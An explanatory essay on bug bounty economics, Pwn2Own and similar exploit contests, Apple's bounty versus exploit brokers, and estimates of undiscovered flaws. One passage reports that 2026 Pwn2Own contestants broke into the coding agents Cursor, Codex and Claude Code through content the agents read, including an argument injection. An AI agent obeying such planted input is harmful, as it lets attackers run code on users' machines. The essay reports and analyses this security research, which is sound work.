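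The data don't fully support this advice. A large, buggy product is likely to attract many hunters and yield many flaws, whether or not the hunters differ from one another. Wang and colleagues also found that a small group of highly productive newcomers accounted for much of the gain after Google raised rewards in 2024, which suggests that it matters which hunters join. Still, a company that is receiving fewer reports can't assume that its product has fewer flaws left to find, since its hunters may have moved to a newer program.

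Researchers disagree about whether new programs take reports away from old ones. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing one. Sridhar and Ng objected that companies may join a platform because its programs are doing well, which would distort the estimate. They used the number of recent data breaches in the news to isolate launches that had other causes, and found no significant effect. Yet in the Stanford version of their study, also called *Hacking for Good*, they found that new programs do reduce reports to existing ones, and they could not confirm that programs receive fewer reports as they age. Since the two versions disagree, the result probably depends heavily on the choice of model.

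### Money and unpaid work

Sridhar and Ng's best-known result is that raising bounties brings in few extra reports. Using more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programs from 2014 to 2020, they estimated an elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2. Their main estimate implies that doubling the bounty would bring a program about half an extra valid report a month, compared with the four that the median program received. They conclude that hackers care mostly about things other than money, and that companies with small budgets can therefore benefit from bounties.

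The estimate is close to the 0.21 that Wang and colleagues found for all flaws at Google, but an average can hide differences between flaws and between hackers. Sridhar and Ng had no data on severity, and at Google the response to higher bounties was far stronger for flaws in the most sensitive products. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that price matters to the best hackers but hardly affects beginners. A small budget may be enough to attract people who want experience, but companies that pay more may still get the reports of the hardest flaws.

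Hunters say that money matters to them. Akgul and colleagues converted survey answers into a weight for each benefit of bug hunting. The chance that a hunter ranks one benefit above another is the first benefit's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Money had a weight of 0.191, learning 0.170 and reputation 0.048, so a hunter would rank money above reputation about 80% of the time, but above learning only 53% of the time. This is compatible with a low elasticity, because people can want more money and still be unable to find many more flaws when rewards rise. A hunter who can't tell how many flaws are left also has little idea what a higher reward is worth.

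Hunters considered the two worst problems to be slow or missing replies and decisions they thought unfair, such as a reduced severity rating. Vague scope, poor support from the platform and duplicate reports came next. Platforms offer to mediate in disputes but usually can't overrule the company. Some hunters found the mediation useful, while others thought it biased because the company pays the platform. Two hunters said they sometimes kept a possible flaw to themselves to avoid an argument about scope, so a company whose program has a bad reputation may not hear about flaws that hackers have already found.

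Few hunters earn a living from the work. Of the 115 people in the survey who gave their income, 90 made less than about $30,000 a year from bounties, and only 12 made $75,000 or more. Most hunted part time. In an older HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 hackers, described in Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, about 3% made at least $100,000 a year. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that the top 7% of hackers submit nearly 40% of valid reports.

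Surveys of active hunters tend to miss people who searched, found nothing and gave up, but the Pentagon's figures include them. Only about 250 of the 1,410 participants sent a report, and even if every valid flaw had come from a different person, at least 90% of participants earned nothing. Some may never have searched, but if each participant had spent ten hours on the websites, the $75,000 in rewards would have averaged about $5 an hour. That unpaid searching helps explain why the bounty looked so cheap compared with hiring a contractor.

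### Buying reports before being able to fix them

Katie Moussouris, who worked for HackerOne after leaving Microsoft, has long argued that many companies buy a bounty program before they are able to fix the flaws it finds. A reported flaw often results from bad practices in writing or testing software. A company that can't trace the cause will keep paying for reports of the same kind of flaw. If it can't even repair the individual flaws, it accumulates a list of weaknesses that outsiders also know about.

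She does not dispute that bounties find flaws. While at HackerOne, she helped lead research with MIT and Harvard on the market for zero-days. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, HackerOne's summary of that work, said that bounties help find flaws faster, especially in less mature software. The closest thing to a platform's reply comes from Sridhar and Ng, of whom Ng worked for HackerOne. They tested a version of her argument by comparing companies of different sizes. They reasoned that if large companies learned more from each report, those companies should receive fewer reports over time. Instead, companies with high revenue received slightly more, by about 0.05 reports a month.

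That result doesn't really address her objection, which is about what happens to the reports afterwards. A count of valid reports can't show whether anyone fixed the cause. Slow repairs also hurt hunters, because an open flaw keeps attracting duplicate reports.

In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Defense Digital Service advises offices to run a bounty only if they have money, senior support and people to help check and repair the flaws. The 2016 trial met those conditions. A repair team was ready before the first report came in, and all 138 flaws were fixed within about five weeks of the trial's end. A private program with a narrow scope lets a smaller company start at a pace it can handle.

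### Uber's payment and the limits of legal protection

Uber opened a public bounty on HackerOne in 2016, partly to find security experts it might hire. In November of that year, two men wrote to the company, saying they had copied its data and demanding at least $100,000. They had used stolen passwords to take records on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers.

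Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through the bounty program, which normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken any data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it under oath ten days before the demand arrived. The public learned of the new breach only a year later, after Uber had changed its chief executive.

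In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Sullivan argued that the payment had protected customers by helping Uber identify the intruders and get the data deleted, and that others at the company knew of it. Paying was not itself the crime, and ordinary bounties often require silence while the company repairs a flaw. But the intruders had taken people's data and demanded money for it, and Uber hid that from the FTC, which was investigating its security. The appeals court also rejected the argument that the nondisclosure agreements had made the intrusion lawful after the fact, so a company has to give permission before a hacker enters its systems.

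The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids access to a computer without authorization, so a researcher who tests someone else's website without permission may break the law without meaning any harm. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. The department said that looking for flaws in order to extort the owners, for example, is not in good faith even if the person calls it research.

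The policy binds only federal prosecutors and does not change the law. A company can still sue, a state can still prosecute under its own statutes, and other countries have their own rules. A bounty program's safe harbor is therefore still valuable. Before the policy existed, Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 hunters, of whom 16 called programs without a safe harbor risky and six would not work on them.

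Even a generous safe harbor covers only the systems a company has the right to let others test. One hunter described testing an in-scope website that sent requests to a series of out-of-scope systems. If a supplier owns some of those systems, the company running the bounty can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that the supplier won't.

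## Pwn2Own and other exploit contests

An exploit contest avoids most of this legal uncertainty, because the organizer supplies the machines that contestants attack. It also pays only for successful break-ins on the day, however good a written report might be. The best known is Pwn2Own, which grew out of Dragos Ruiu's 2007 challenge to break into a MacBook and which the Zero Day Initiative now runs three times a year. ("Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a machine, and early winners kept the laptop.)

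### From price list to patch

The Zero Day Initiative's rules for the May 2025 contest in Berlin set a cash prize for each target, ranging from $20,000 to $500,000. The top prize was for remotely taking over a Tesla's Autopilot computer with unrestricted control. Contestants registered at least a week ahead, and a random draw set the order of attempts on each target.

A Pwn2Own contestant gets three attempts of ten minutes each, on a fully updated product with its default settings. The exploit has to run from a single command, with no further help from the contestant. The first winner earns the full prize, and later winners usually earn less. At the 2026 Berlin contest, the first successful attack on Windows 11 earned $30,000 and the fifth earned $7,500.

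Winners immediately give the organizer, the Zero Day Initiative, their working exploit and a white paper explaining every flaw it uses. Those who don't provide the paper are disqualified. The organizer then privately passes the details to the product's maker, who has 90 days to release a fix before the flaw becomes public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*. The organizer has a commercial interest in the contest because its parent company, Trend Micro, sells security products. Trend Micro's business unit TrendAI (2026) advertises that customers get protection an average of three months before everyone else.

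### What a working exploit settles, and what it leaves out

In the Pentagon's 2016 trial, only about one report in nine was valid and new. Pwn2Own's organizers have much less to sort out, because a successful demonstration proves that the flaw is real and exploitable. They also set the prizes in advance, which removes most arguments about severity.

Contestants can still lose prize money if someone already knew about their flaw, a situation the contest calls a collision. On the first day of the October 2026 contest in Ireland, three teams each chained four flaws to break into Samsung's Galaxy S26. Ikotas Labs, a Japanese company, earned $11,000 for a chain that included one flaw Samsung already knew about. The other two teams' chains each contained three known flaws, according to Cybernews' *Hackers crack Samsung Galaxy S26 with single email in zero-day attack* (2026). These collisions also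 show that a fully updated phone can contain flaws that others have already found.

Requiring a working exploit excludes many serious flaws. Every entry in Berlin in 2025 had to run the attacker's code on the target, so the exposed keys that Kevin Finisterre found at DJI would have earned nothing. Products that change often are also poor targets. In Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), a researcher who helped with the disclosures notes that a contestant can spend weeks on an exploit for Ollama, a program for running AI models locally, and then have an update break it.

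A contestant also needs only one working exploit to win. Teams that attacked Megatron Bridge, Nvidia's tool for converting AI models between formats, said they had found many. Unless they report the unused ones separately, Nvidia may fix the winning flaw and never hear about the rest. Charlie Miller's second Safari exploit kept working for a year for much the same reason.

Pwn2Own Berlin drew a record number of entries in 2026, and the organizers turned some away. Dustin Childs, who announces the contests for the Zero Day Initiative, set out new entry rules in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). Contestants now need to have earned at least $15,000 from the program over their lifetime, with exceptions for up to ten newcomers, and the contest accepts at most 80 entries. These rules keep the event manageable but give up some of the benefit that Maillart and colleagues saw in recruiting new hunters.

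### From a MacBook to a million dollars

In 2007, Dino Dai Zovi found a flaw overnight that let a web page take over a MacBook, and a colleague at the conference used it to win Pwn2Own. The early prizes were $10,000, according to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own*. By 2013 the contest offered $100,000 for breaking into Chrome. It added cars in 2019, and its autumn event covers phones, printers and other devices.

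Recent contests have each paid more than $1 million. The first row below comes from Paganini's *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024* (2024). Childs announced the next three totals in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025), *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025) and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). The last row comes from an Austrian news report, Heute's *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen*. The averages are simple division.

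| Contest | Main targets | Zero-days | Paid | Average per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, March 2024 | Browsers, business software, cars | 29 | $1,132,500 | $39,100 |
| Berlin, May 2025 | Business software, browsers, AI tools | 28 | $1,078,750 | $38,500 |
| Ireland, October 2025 | Phones, printers, home devices | 73 | $1,024,750 | $14,000 |
| Berlin, May 2026 | Business software, browsers, AI tools | 47 | $1,298,250 | $27,600 |
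| Ireland, October 2026 | Phones, printers, home devices, AI tools | 98 | $1,262,000 | $12,900 |

At the 2026 contest in Ireland, 51 of 63 attempts succeeded, including all seven on the Galaxy S26 and three of four on Google's Pixel 10, according to Dotekomanie's Czech report *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026). Teams spend months preparing and usually enter only when they think they have a working exploit, so the success rate of about four in five mostly reflects how well they judge their own work, not how likely an attempt to hack a new product is to succeed.

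### Why one flaw is rarely enough for a browser

Dai Zovi needed only one flaw because a web page that took over the browser could then reach the user's files with little to stop it. Software makers have since added several defenses. One stops a program from running data as if it were code. Another places parts of the program at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker often needs a separate flaw to find them. The sandbox confines any code the attacker still manages to run.

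The 2025 prize list follows these stages. Running code inside Chrome's confined page process paid $60,000, and also escaping the sandbox raised the prize to $150,000. A contestant could earn another $80,000 by also breaking out of the virtual machine, a simulated computer running the browser. Each stage normally requires at least one more flaw.

Orange Tsai, of the Taiwanese team DEVCORE, won $175,000 in Berlin in 2026 by chaining four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser. All four were logic bugs, which are mistakes in what a program allows rather than in how it handles memory. An attacker can use such bugs to make a program misuse its own functions without triggering its memory defenses. But the sandbox checks what the page process may do, so the attacker has to find a series of permitted steps that leads outside it. For example, one mistake might let a page reach a function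 it shouldn't, and another might make that function accept an unsafe request. TrendAI did not say what each of the flaws did.

Long chains are also more likely to stop working before the contest, because fixing any one flaw can break the whole attack. If each flaw had a 5% chance of being fixed in any given month, an exploit using one flaw would have a 74% chance of still working after six months, while one using four would have a 29% chance.

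A single flaw can still compromise products with fewer layers of defense. In Ireland in 2026, one team took over a Lexmark printer with one memory flaw. More layers don't always prevent this. In Berlin, STARLabs SG won $200,000 for using a single memory flaw to escape VMware's ESXi, software that isolates virtual machines that share a server.

### AI products, but mostly ordinary flaws

Pwn2Own added an AI category at its 2025 Berlin contest, with prizes of $20,000 to $40,000 for six targets. Four were databases or servers that AI applications use, one was Ollama, and one was Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to graphics chips. Seven of the contest's 28 zero-days came from this category. In Redis, a widely used database, contestants found a critical misuse of freed memory, the kind of flaw that outsiders most often reported in Chromium. A flaw in the Container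 Toolkit gave attackers more privileges than intended. Contestants also exploited Chroma, a database for AI applications, and Nvidia's Triton server. These were flaws in conventional software, and exploiting them did not require manipulating a model.

In 2026 the organizers listed 13 AI targets and added coding agents, which write and run programs at a user's request. Contestants tried ten and succeeded against nine. They broke into all three of the listed coding agents, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The payments for hacking AI products listed in OpenNET's *На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов* (2026) add up to about $500,000, nearly two-fifths of the prize money.

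The coding agents are harder to classify. Like a prompt injection, an attack on one has to start with something the agent reads, such as a web page or a code repository. Trend Micro traced the weaknesses to the powerful developer tools underlying the agents, and to agents that ask users to approve risks they may be unable to judge. In October, Ikotas Labs broke into Codex again with a single argument injection, an old type of flaw in which a program mistakes supplied text for one of its own command options. The model may have contributed to the attack, but the published descriptions are too general to show how much.

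The October rules excluded jailbreaks and model outputs that do not cross a security boundary. An entry could count if it made a coding agent run an attacker's code without permission, but not if it only made the agent write something harmful. Pwn2Own therefore tests whether an AI product protects the computer it runs on. Its results are little evidence of whether the product's model refuses dangerous requests, which other contests test.

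### Do higher prices mean better security?

Rising exploit prices may mean that a product has become harder to break into. The longer chains support this explanation, but posted prices are weak evidence for it. Linux Magazine's *Pwn2Own and Pwnium 3 Details Announced* (2013) lists a $100,000 prize for Chrome, compared with $150,000 for a sandbox escape in 2025. US consumer prices rose by about 38% over that period, so the real increase was only around 9%. The prize for Adobe Reader fell from $70,000 to $50,000, which probably doesn't mean that Reader had become easier to attack.

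A sponsor can also raise a price for its own reasons. An exploit of the Container Toolkit was worth $30,000 in 2025. A year later, after Nvidia joined as a sponsor and brought its own category of products, a single flaw in the toolkit earned $50,000. Governments and exploit brokers compete for some of the same exploits, which pushes prices up whether or not the products have become more secure. The organizer also pays more for the targets it most wants contestants to attack.

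The number of people who can produce an exploit for a given prize is more informative than the prize alone. Between the two Berlin contests, zero-days rose by 68% while the average payment per zero-day fell by 28%. Part of the change must come from the new AI targets, many of which carried small prizes. But all the teams that Trend Micro's researcher asked had used language models, mostly for white papers and often for finding flaws or writing exploits. They reported many false leads when searching for flaws. If these tools make exploits faster to produce, the same prize will attract more entries even when the products are no weaker.

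### The million-dollar prize that nobody won

The largest offer at the 2025 Ireland contest was $1 million for taking over WhatsApp without any action by the user. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, was a partner in the event. A contestant from Team Z3 was due to attempt it on the last day, and Childs promoted the attempt as the exploit everyone was talking about. The team then withdrew, saying its research was not ready for a public demonstration.

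WhatsApp later told SecurityWeek that the two flaws it had received were low-impact and could not be used to run an attacker's code. If that account is accurate and complete, the team never had a winning exploit. The following year, Childs wrote that the contest had nearly seen one and put WhatsApp back on the target list, saying "We know the bugs are out there." He gave no evidence for this and had a contest to promote. WhatsApp also had a reason to play down the flaws.

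Even a complete account of Team Z3's work would cover only one team, and as with an ordinary bounty, nobody knows who else searched and failed. Someone with a working exploit might have preferred to keep it or sell it elsewhere. The unclaimed prize shows only that nobody had a working exploit ready that week and was willing to hand it over on those terms.

A single failed attempt at an exploit contest is weak evidence that a product is secure. Only one team attacked Oracle's Autonomous AI Database in Berlin in May 2026, and it failed. In October another team broke into the database with five zero-days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026). Some of those flaws may not have existed in May, but the earlier result reflected only one team's attempt.

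### China keeps its researchers at home

Chinese teams were among the strongest at Pwn2Own until 2017. In 2018 the Chinese government stopped them from competing in foreign contests, and that November the city of Chengdu hosted the first Tianfu Cup, which had a similar format and many of the same targets.

Qixun Zhao, of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, won $200,000 at the contest in Chengdu for taking over an iPhone through a web page. Apple released a fix in January 2019. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese intelligence had used the exploit against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, before the fix came out. The contests in Chengdu and Vancouver both offer large prizes for public demonstrations, so the important difference for users is who gets the exploit before the maker fixes the flaw.

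In September 2021, China began requiring makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, so the state can learn of flaws long before users have a fix. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's maker. The Zero Day Initiative is a foreign third party, so a Chinese contestant could not lawfully give it a winning exploit. Pwn2Own has therefore lost a large group of skilled contestants, which makes its unclaimed prizes even weaker evidence that a product is secure.

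### A contest that never closes

Google's kernelCTF, which began in 2023, is a contest to exploit the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory and hardware. Google runs servers with particular versions of the kernel, and a contestant who gains full control of one can read a secret string, called a flag, and submit it as proof. ("CTF" stands for "capture the flag," a common type of hacking competition.) As at Pwn2Own, the exploit has to work, but kernelCTF has no closing date, so contestants can try whenever they are ready.

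Google usually pays only the first successful entry for each new version, so contestants still race, and the winner has sometimes finished within seconds of a version going live. Google also accepts exploits for flaws that are already public if its servers are still vulnerable, whereas Pwn2Own would cut the payment or reject the exploit. Google is buying knowledge of how attackers turn a kernel flaw into full control, as well as the flaws themselves.

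Because the target stays much the same, patterns emerge that a three-day event could easily miss. In 2023 Google reviewed 42 exploits from kernelCTF's predecessor and found that 60% used io_uring, a part of Linux that speeds up reading and writing data. It had paid about $1 million for those exploits. Google then disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and on its production servers, and restricted it on Android, removing a whole route of attack instead of fixing flaws one at a time.

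## Apple's bounty and the rival market for exploits

Apple has paid outsiders for iPhone flaws since 2016. Brokers, which buy exploits and resell them to governments, have advertised higher prices than Apple's throughout that time. Investigators also keep finding attacks that use flaws nobody had reported to Apple. Apple's program is therefore a useful case for studying what even a well-funded bounty misses.

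### From invited experts to a $2 million award

Apple's first program was open only to researchers it invited and paid up to $200,000. A week later Exodus Intelligence, a broker, offered $500,000 for exploits of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, according to techyes. Apple launched a public version in 2020, according to AppleInsider. Apple says that by October 2025 it had paid more than 800 researchers over $35 million, an average of about $44,000 each. It paid $500,000 each for several reports, so the typical researcher probably received less than the average.

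That month Apple announced much higher maximums, which took effect in November.

| Attack on an iPhone | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Over a network, with no action by the user ("zero-click") | $1 million | $2 million |
| Over a network, with one click by the user | $250,000 | $1 million |
| By radio, from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| With the locked phone in hand | $250,000 | $500,000 |
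| From a malicious app already on the phone | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Apple's published reward table lists bonuses of 50% for a flaw in newly added test software and 100% for getting past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that protects likely targets of spyware. The bonuses add together, so an exploit that earned both would raise a $2 million reward to $5 million.

Apple cut some other rewards. Csaba Fitzl, who researches Mac security, complained in a post reported by AppleInsider that the payment for fully bypassing the Mac's privacy permissions had fallen from $30,500 to $5,000. Apple had said it would pay less for kinds of attack it rarely sees in the real world. That is a reasonable way to spend a budget, although Apple can't count attacks that nobody detects.

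Apple had never received an exploit that completely bypassed Gatekeeper, which checks apps downloaded to a Mac, or one that gained broad unauthorized access to iCloud, its online storage. It responded by raising the rewards for these exploits to $100,000 and $1 million, respectively. Apple evidently did not take the lack of reports as proof that such exploits were impossible.

### Proof built into the device

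Apple also introduced "target flags", which work much like the secret strings in Google's kernelCTF. When a device starts, it picks random numbers and stores them where any program can read them. A researcher must make the attacked program use one of those numbers in a way that requires a certain degree of control, such as writing to a chosen place in memory or running code. The program crashes, and the crash report records what happened. Apple ties each degree of control to a reward.

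The flags address two of the hunters' main complaints, slow decisions and disputed severity ratings. MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025) notes that Apple used to pay after it had fixed a flaw, which could take months. Apple now processes the reward once an engineer confirms the flag. A researcher with only part of a chain can submit that part immediately and the full chain later, which may increase the reward. But the full chain has to arrive before Apple releases the fix, and Apple's engineers can start working on one as soon as they receive the first part.

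Flags don't cover every category, and Apple's other rules are strict. Under its published guidelines, Apple rewards only the first complete report of a flaw, even if someone else sent an incomplete one earlier. Researchers must not disclose the flaw until Apple releases a fix. If a researcher repeatedly reports unproven flaws, Apple may pause its review of their reports for 180 days, except for those that capture a flag.

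In August 2026 news emerged that Apple had also capped the number of open reports per researcher, because amateurs using AI were sending in flaws that did not exist. The cap stopped Bynario, a security startup, from submitting a real macOS flaw that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). The flaw was one of more than 50 that the company had found in three weeks using ChatGPT. Researchers can ask for a higher limit, and Apple has since contacted the company.

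### What brokers offer

Brokers traditionally kept their prices private, according to Fortune (2016). But in 2015 Zerodium offered up to $1 million for an iOS 9 exploit, announced that one team had won, and then published a price list with a top iOS price of $500,000, SecurityWeek reported.

Later price lists went much higher. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $3 million in 2019 and up to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The 2024 maximum was for zero-click exploits that arrive by text message. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* and SC Magazine both give a range of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, but SC Magazine lists iMessage exploits separately, at $3 million to $5 million.

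| Date | Buyer | Highest advertised price for an iPhone exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000, after a one-time offer of $1 million |
| August 2016 | Apple | $200,000 |
| August 2016 | Exodus Intelligence | $500,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| Last public list | Zerodium | $2 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million |
| November 2025 | Apple | $2 million, or $5 million with bonuses |

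In 2016, Exodus offered 2.5 times as much as Apple. Crowdfense's 2024 price was five to seven times Apple's maximum at the time, and 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's new maximum. Apple's increase therefore brought the ratio roughly back to its 2016 level.

These are advertised prices, and an exploit may sell for much more or much less. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised as much as $20 million. SecurityWeek reported that its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, suggested Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their outdated price lists showed. He had his own offer to promote, but brokers do have little reason to tell competitors what they pay.

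Court cases and leaks occasionally reveal what exploits actually sell for. Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for the US defense contractor L3Harris, stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, or about $162,500 each, according to Miner World's *Рынок 0-day уязвимостей*. Emails leaked from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team in 2015 showed that an exploit for Adobe's Flash Player sold for $45,000. Both prices are far below the millions at the top of the lists, though stolen exploits may sell at a discount, and neither case gives the price of a complete iPhone chain.

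### Why Apple can pay less than a broker

An attack that depends on a chain of flaws stops working when Apple fixes any one of them. Crowdfense lists prices of $2.5 million to $3.5 million for a full attack through Safari, the iPhone's browser. Apple pays up to $10,000 for the first step, running code inside the sandboxed page process, and up to $300,000 if the exploit also escapes the sandbox. A $10,000 report could therefore disable an exploit worth millions, at least until its owner finds another flaw to replace the fixed one.

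Brokers also pay for things Apple doesn't need. TrendAI, whose Zero Day Initiative competes for the same researchers, says that brokers pay a premium because the flaw stays secret and usable as a weapon. A broker can sell the same exploit to several governments, so it can pay the finder more. Brokers also usually demand exclusive use, which has no extra value to Apple once it has released a fix.

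Part of the premium compensates the seller for risk. Brokers often pay in installments that stop if the maker fixes the flaw. Suppose a broker promises $3 million in 12 monthly payments of $250,000, with the first paid immediately, and there is a 5% chance each month that Apple fixes the flaw. The seller would receive about $2.3 million on average, which is much closer to Apple's $2 million. A seller who dislikes uncertainty, or who could earn one of Apple's bonuses, might reasonably choose Apple.

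Selling to a broker can also be illegal. The US government sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, and Williams received more than seven years in prison. A researcher who reports to Apple can claim public credit once the fix is out, which helps in finding work. Many researchers also don't want to help a government spy on people, and a seller cannot control where an exploit ends up.

None of this helps Apple reach people who never consider selling to it. Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company that sells phone-hacking tools to police forces, employs engineers to develop exploits. These engineers draw salaries, have signed nondisclosure agreements and don't own the flaws they find, so Apple could triple its rewards and still not receive those flaws.

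### Attacks that the bounty did not prevent

When Apple raised its rewards, it said the only system-level attacks on iPhones it had observed came from spyware aimed at very few people. Five months later, Google and the security company iVerify revealed Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits arranged in five complete chains. Google traced the kit from a surveillance company's customer in February 2025 to suspected Russian spies that July and to criminals in China by December, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits Across Five Chains* (2026). How the kit changed hands is unclear. iVerify called it the first known mass attack on iPhones.

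Coruna worked only on iOS versions up to 17.2.1, and Apple had fixed one of the kit's main browser flaws in January 2024. A more recent kit, DarkSword, combined six flaws. The dates in Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026) show that Apple fixed three of them only after attackers had begun using them. The bounty had failed to bring in a report of those three before the attacks began.

Even a prompt report protects only people who install the update. The security companies iVerify and Lookout estimated that 220 million to 270 million iPhones were still running versions exposed to DarkSword (iTnews' *Researchers uncover 'Darksword' iPhone spyware*). Apple replied that the attacks targeted out-of-date software. On November 16, 2026, criminals used the websites of 178 organizations, including the BBC and HSBC, to try both kits on visitors (Hindustan Times' *iPhone users targeted in 178-website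 cyberattack*).

Apple's $2 million award is meant for rarer exploits. In December 2025 and January 2026, just after the award took effect, someone used a zero-click iMessage exploit to install the Pegasus spyware on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student movement (The Hacker News, *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone*, 2026). The award was too new for this case to show that it had failed. In September 2026, Apple fixed another flaw that attackers had targeted, after Meta's product security team reported it (Kovacs, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, 2026).

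### Do hunters find the flaws that attackers hold?

A bounty hurts attackers most when hunters report the same flaws that attackers are keeping secret. Two studies published in 2017 reached very different estimates of how often people independently find the same flaw.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the research institute RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found it. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection.

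In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined public records of more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were discovered independently by two or more people within a year. For Android, the rate reached 20% within 90 days.

The studies measured different kinds of overlap. Herr and colleagues mostly counted cases in which two honest reporters found the same flaw. Those reporters often sought the same rewards and used similar tools, so they had a good chance of finding the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart compared one skilled group's secret collection of flaws with what later became public. The flaws in that collection had all proved exploitable, and many were probably harder to find. Ablon and Bogart also could not count rediscoveries that were also kept secret, so their rate understates total rediscovery.

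Estimates also depend on definitions. Atefi and colleagues later found rates of about 9% for stable releases of Chromium and Firefox, around half the estimate of Herr and colleagues, although both teams used browser issue trackers.

The RAND figure is more relevant to a company running a bounty, because it starts from flaws that someone was keeping secret. If it applied to a spyware maker with 100 zero-days, public reports would expose about six of them in a year. The spyware maker could probably find replacements faster than that. But the figure comes from a single group whose collection ended in 2016, before Apple opened its bounty to the public, so it may not describe the iPhone market today.

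### Estimating the flaws that nobody has reported

The overlap between searchers' findings can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two groups search the same product separately. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The first group found 12 of the second group's 30, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first group has found 40% of everything, so the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The same calculation is usually written as

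$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each group found and *m* is the number they share. Together the groups found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither has seen.

The second list is rarely a fair sample, because some flaws are easier to find than others and both groups find the easy ones first. The product might actually have 40 easy flaws and 100 hard ones. Each group could find 20 of the easy flaws, with 10 in common. The first group could also find 20 hard flaws and the second 10, with 2 in common. The totals would again be 40, 30 and 12, and the formula would again give 100. But the product would have 140 flaws, with 82 unseen, nearly twice the 42 that the formula implies. Of those 82, 72 would be hard to find.

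The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one group tests only the browser and the other only the messaging app, because they will find few of the same flaws. Prompt repairs also raise the estimate, because the second group can't find a flaw that has already been fixed. Atefi and colleagues found that staff and outsiders tend to report different kinds of flaws, so comparing their lists could produce too high an estimate. The overlap with flaws known to attackers would matter most, but nobody can measure it because attackers don't publish a list.

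### Flaws outside a bounty's reach

Some flaws go unnoticed because no bounty program covers them. Volunteers maintain Log4j, a free software library that Java programs use to record their activity. From 2013 the library contained a flaw, later named Log4Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server by getting it to record a particular kind of text. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported the flaw in November 2021, and attackers were exploiting it widely within weeks. Many companies whose products relied on Log4j ran bounties, but each could regard the library as someone else's responsibility. Apple still tells researchers to report flaws in third-party software to that software's developer, who may have no money for rewards. The common fund that Charlie Miller proposed in 2009 could have paid researchers to find such flaws.

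Hunters mostly look for mistakes, and sabotage is harder to spot because its author is trying to hide it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. In early 2024 this person released versions containing a back door that could have given its owner access to many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was not seeking a reward, discovered it in March while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long.

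Other attacks start in systems that outsiders have no permission to test. In 2020 investigators found that spies had entered the internal system that SolarWinds, a maker of network software, used to assemble its products, and had added malicious code to an update that went to as many as 18,000 customers. A hunter could have examined the finished update, but not the system where the tampering happened. The attack on 178 organizations in November 2026 came through Optimizely, whose testing tool they all used on their websites. None of those organizations could have authorized a hunter to break into Optimizely.

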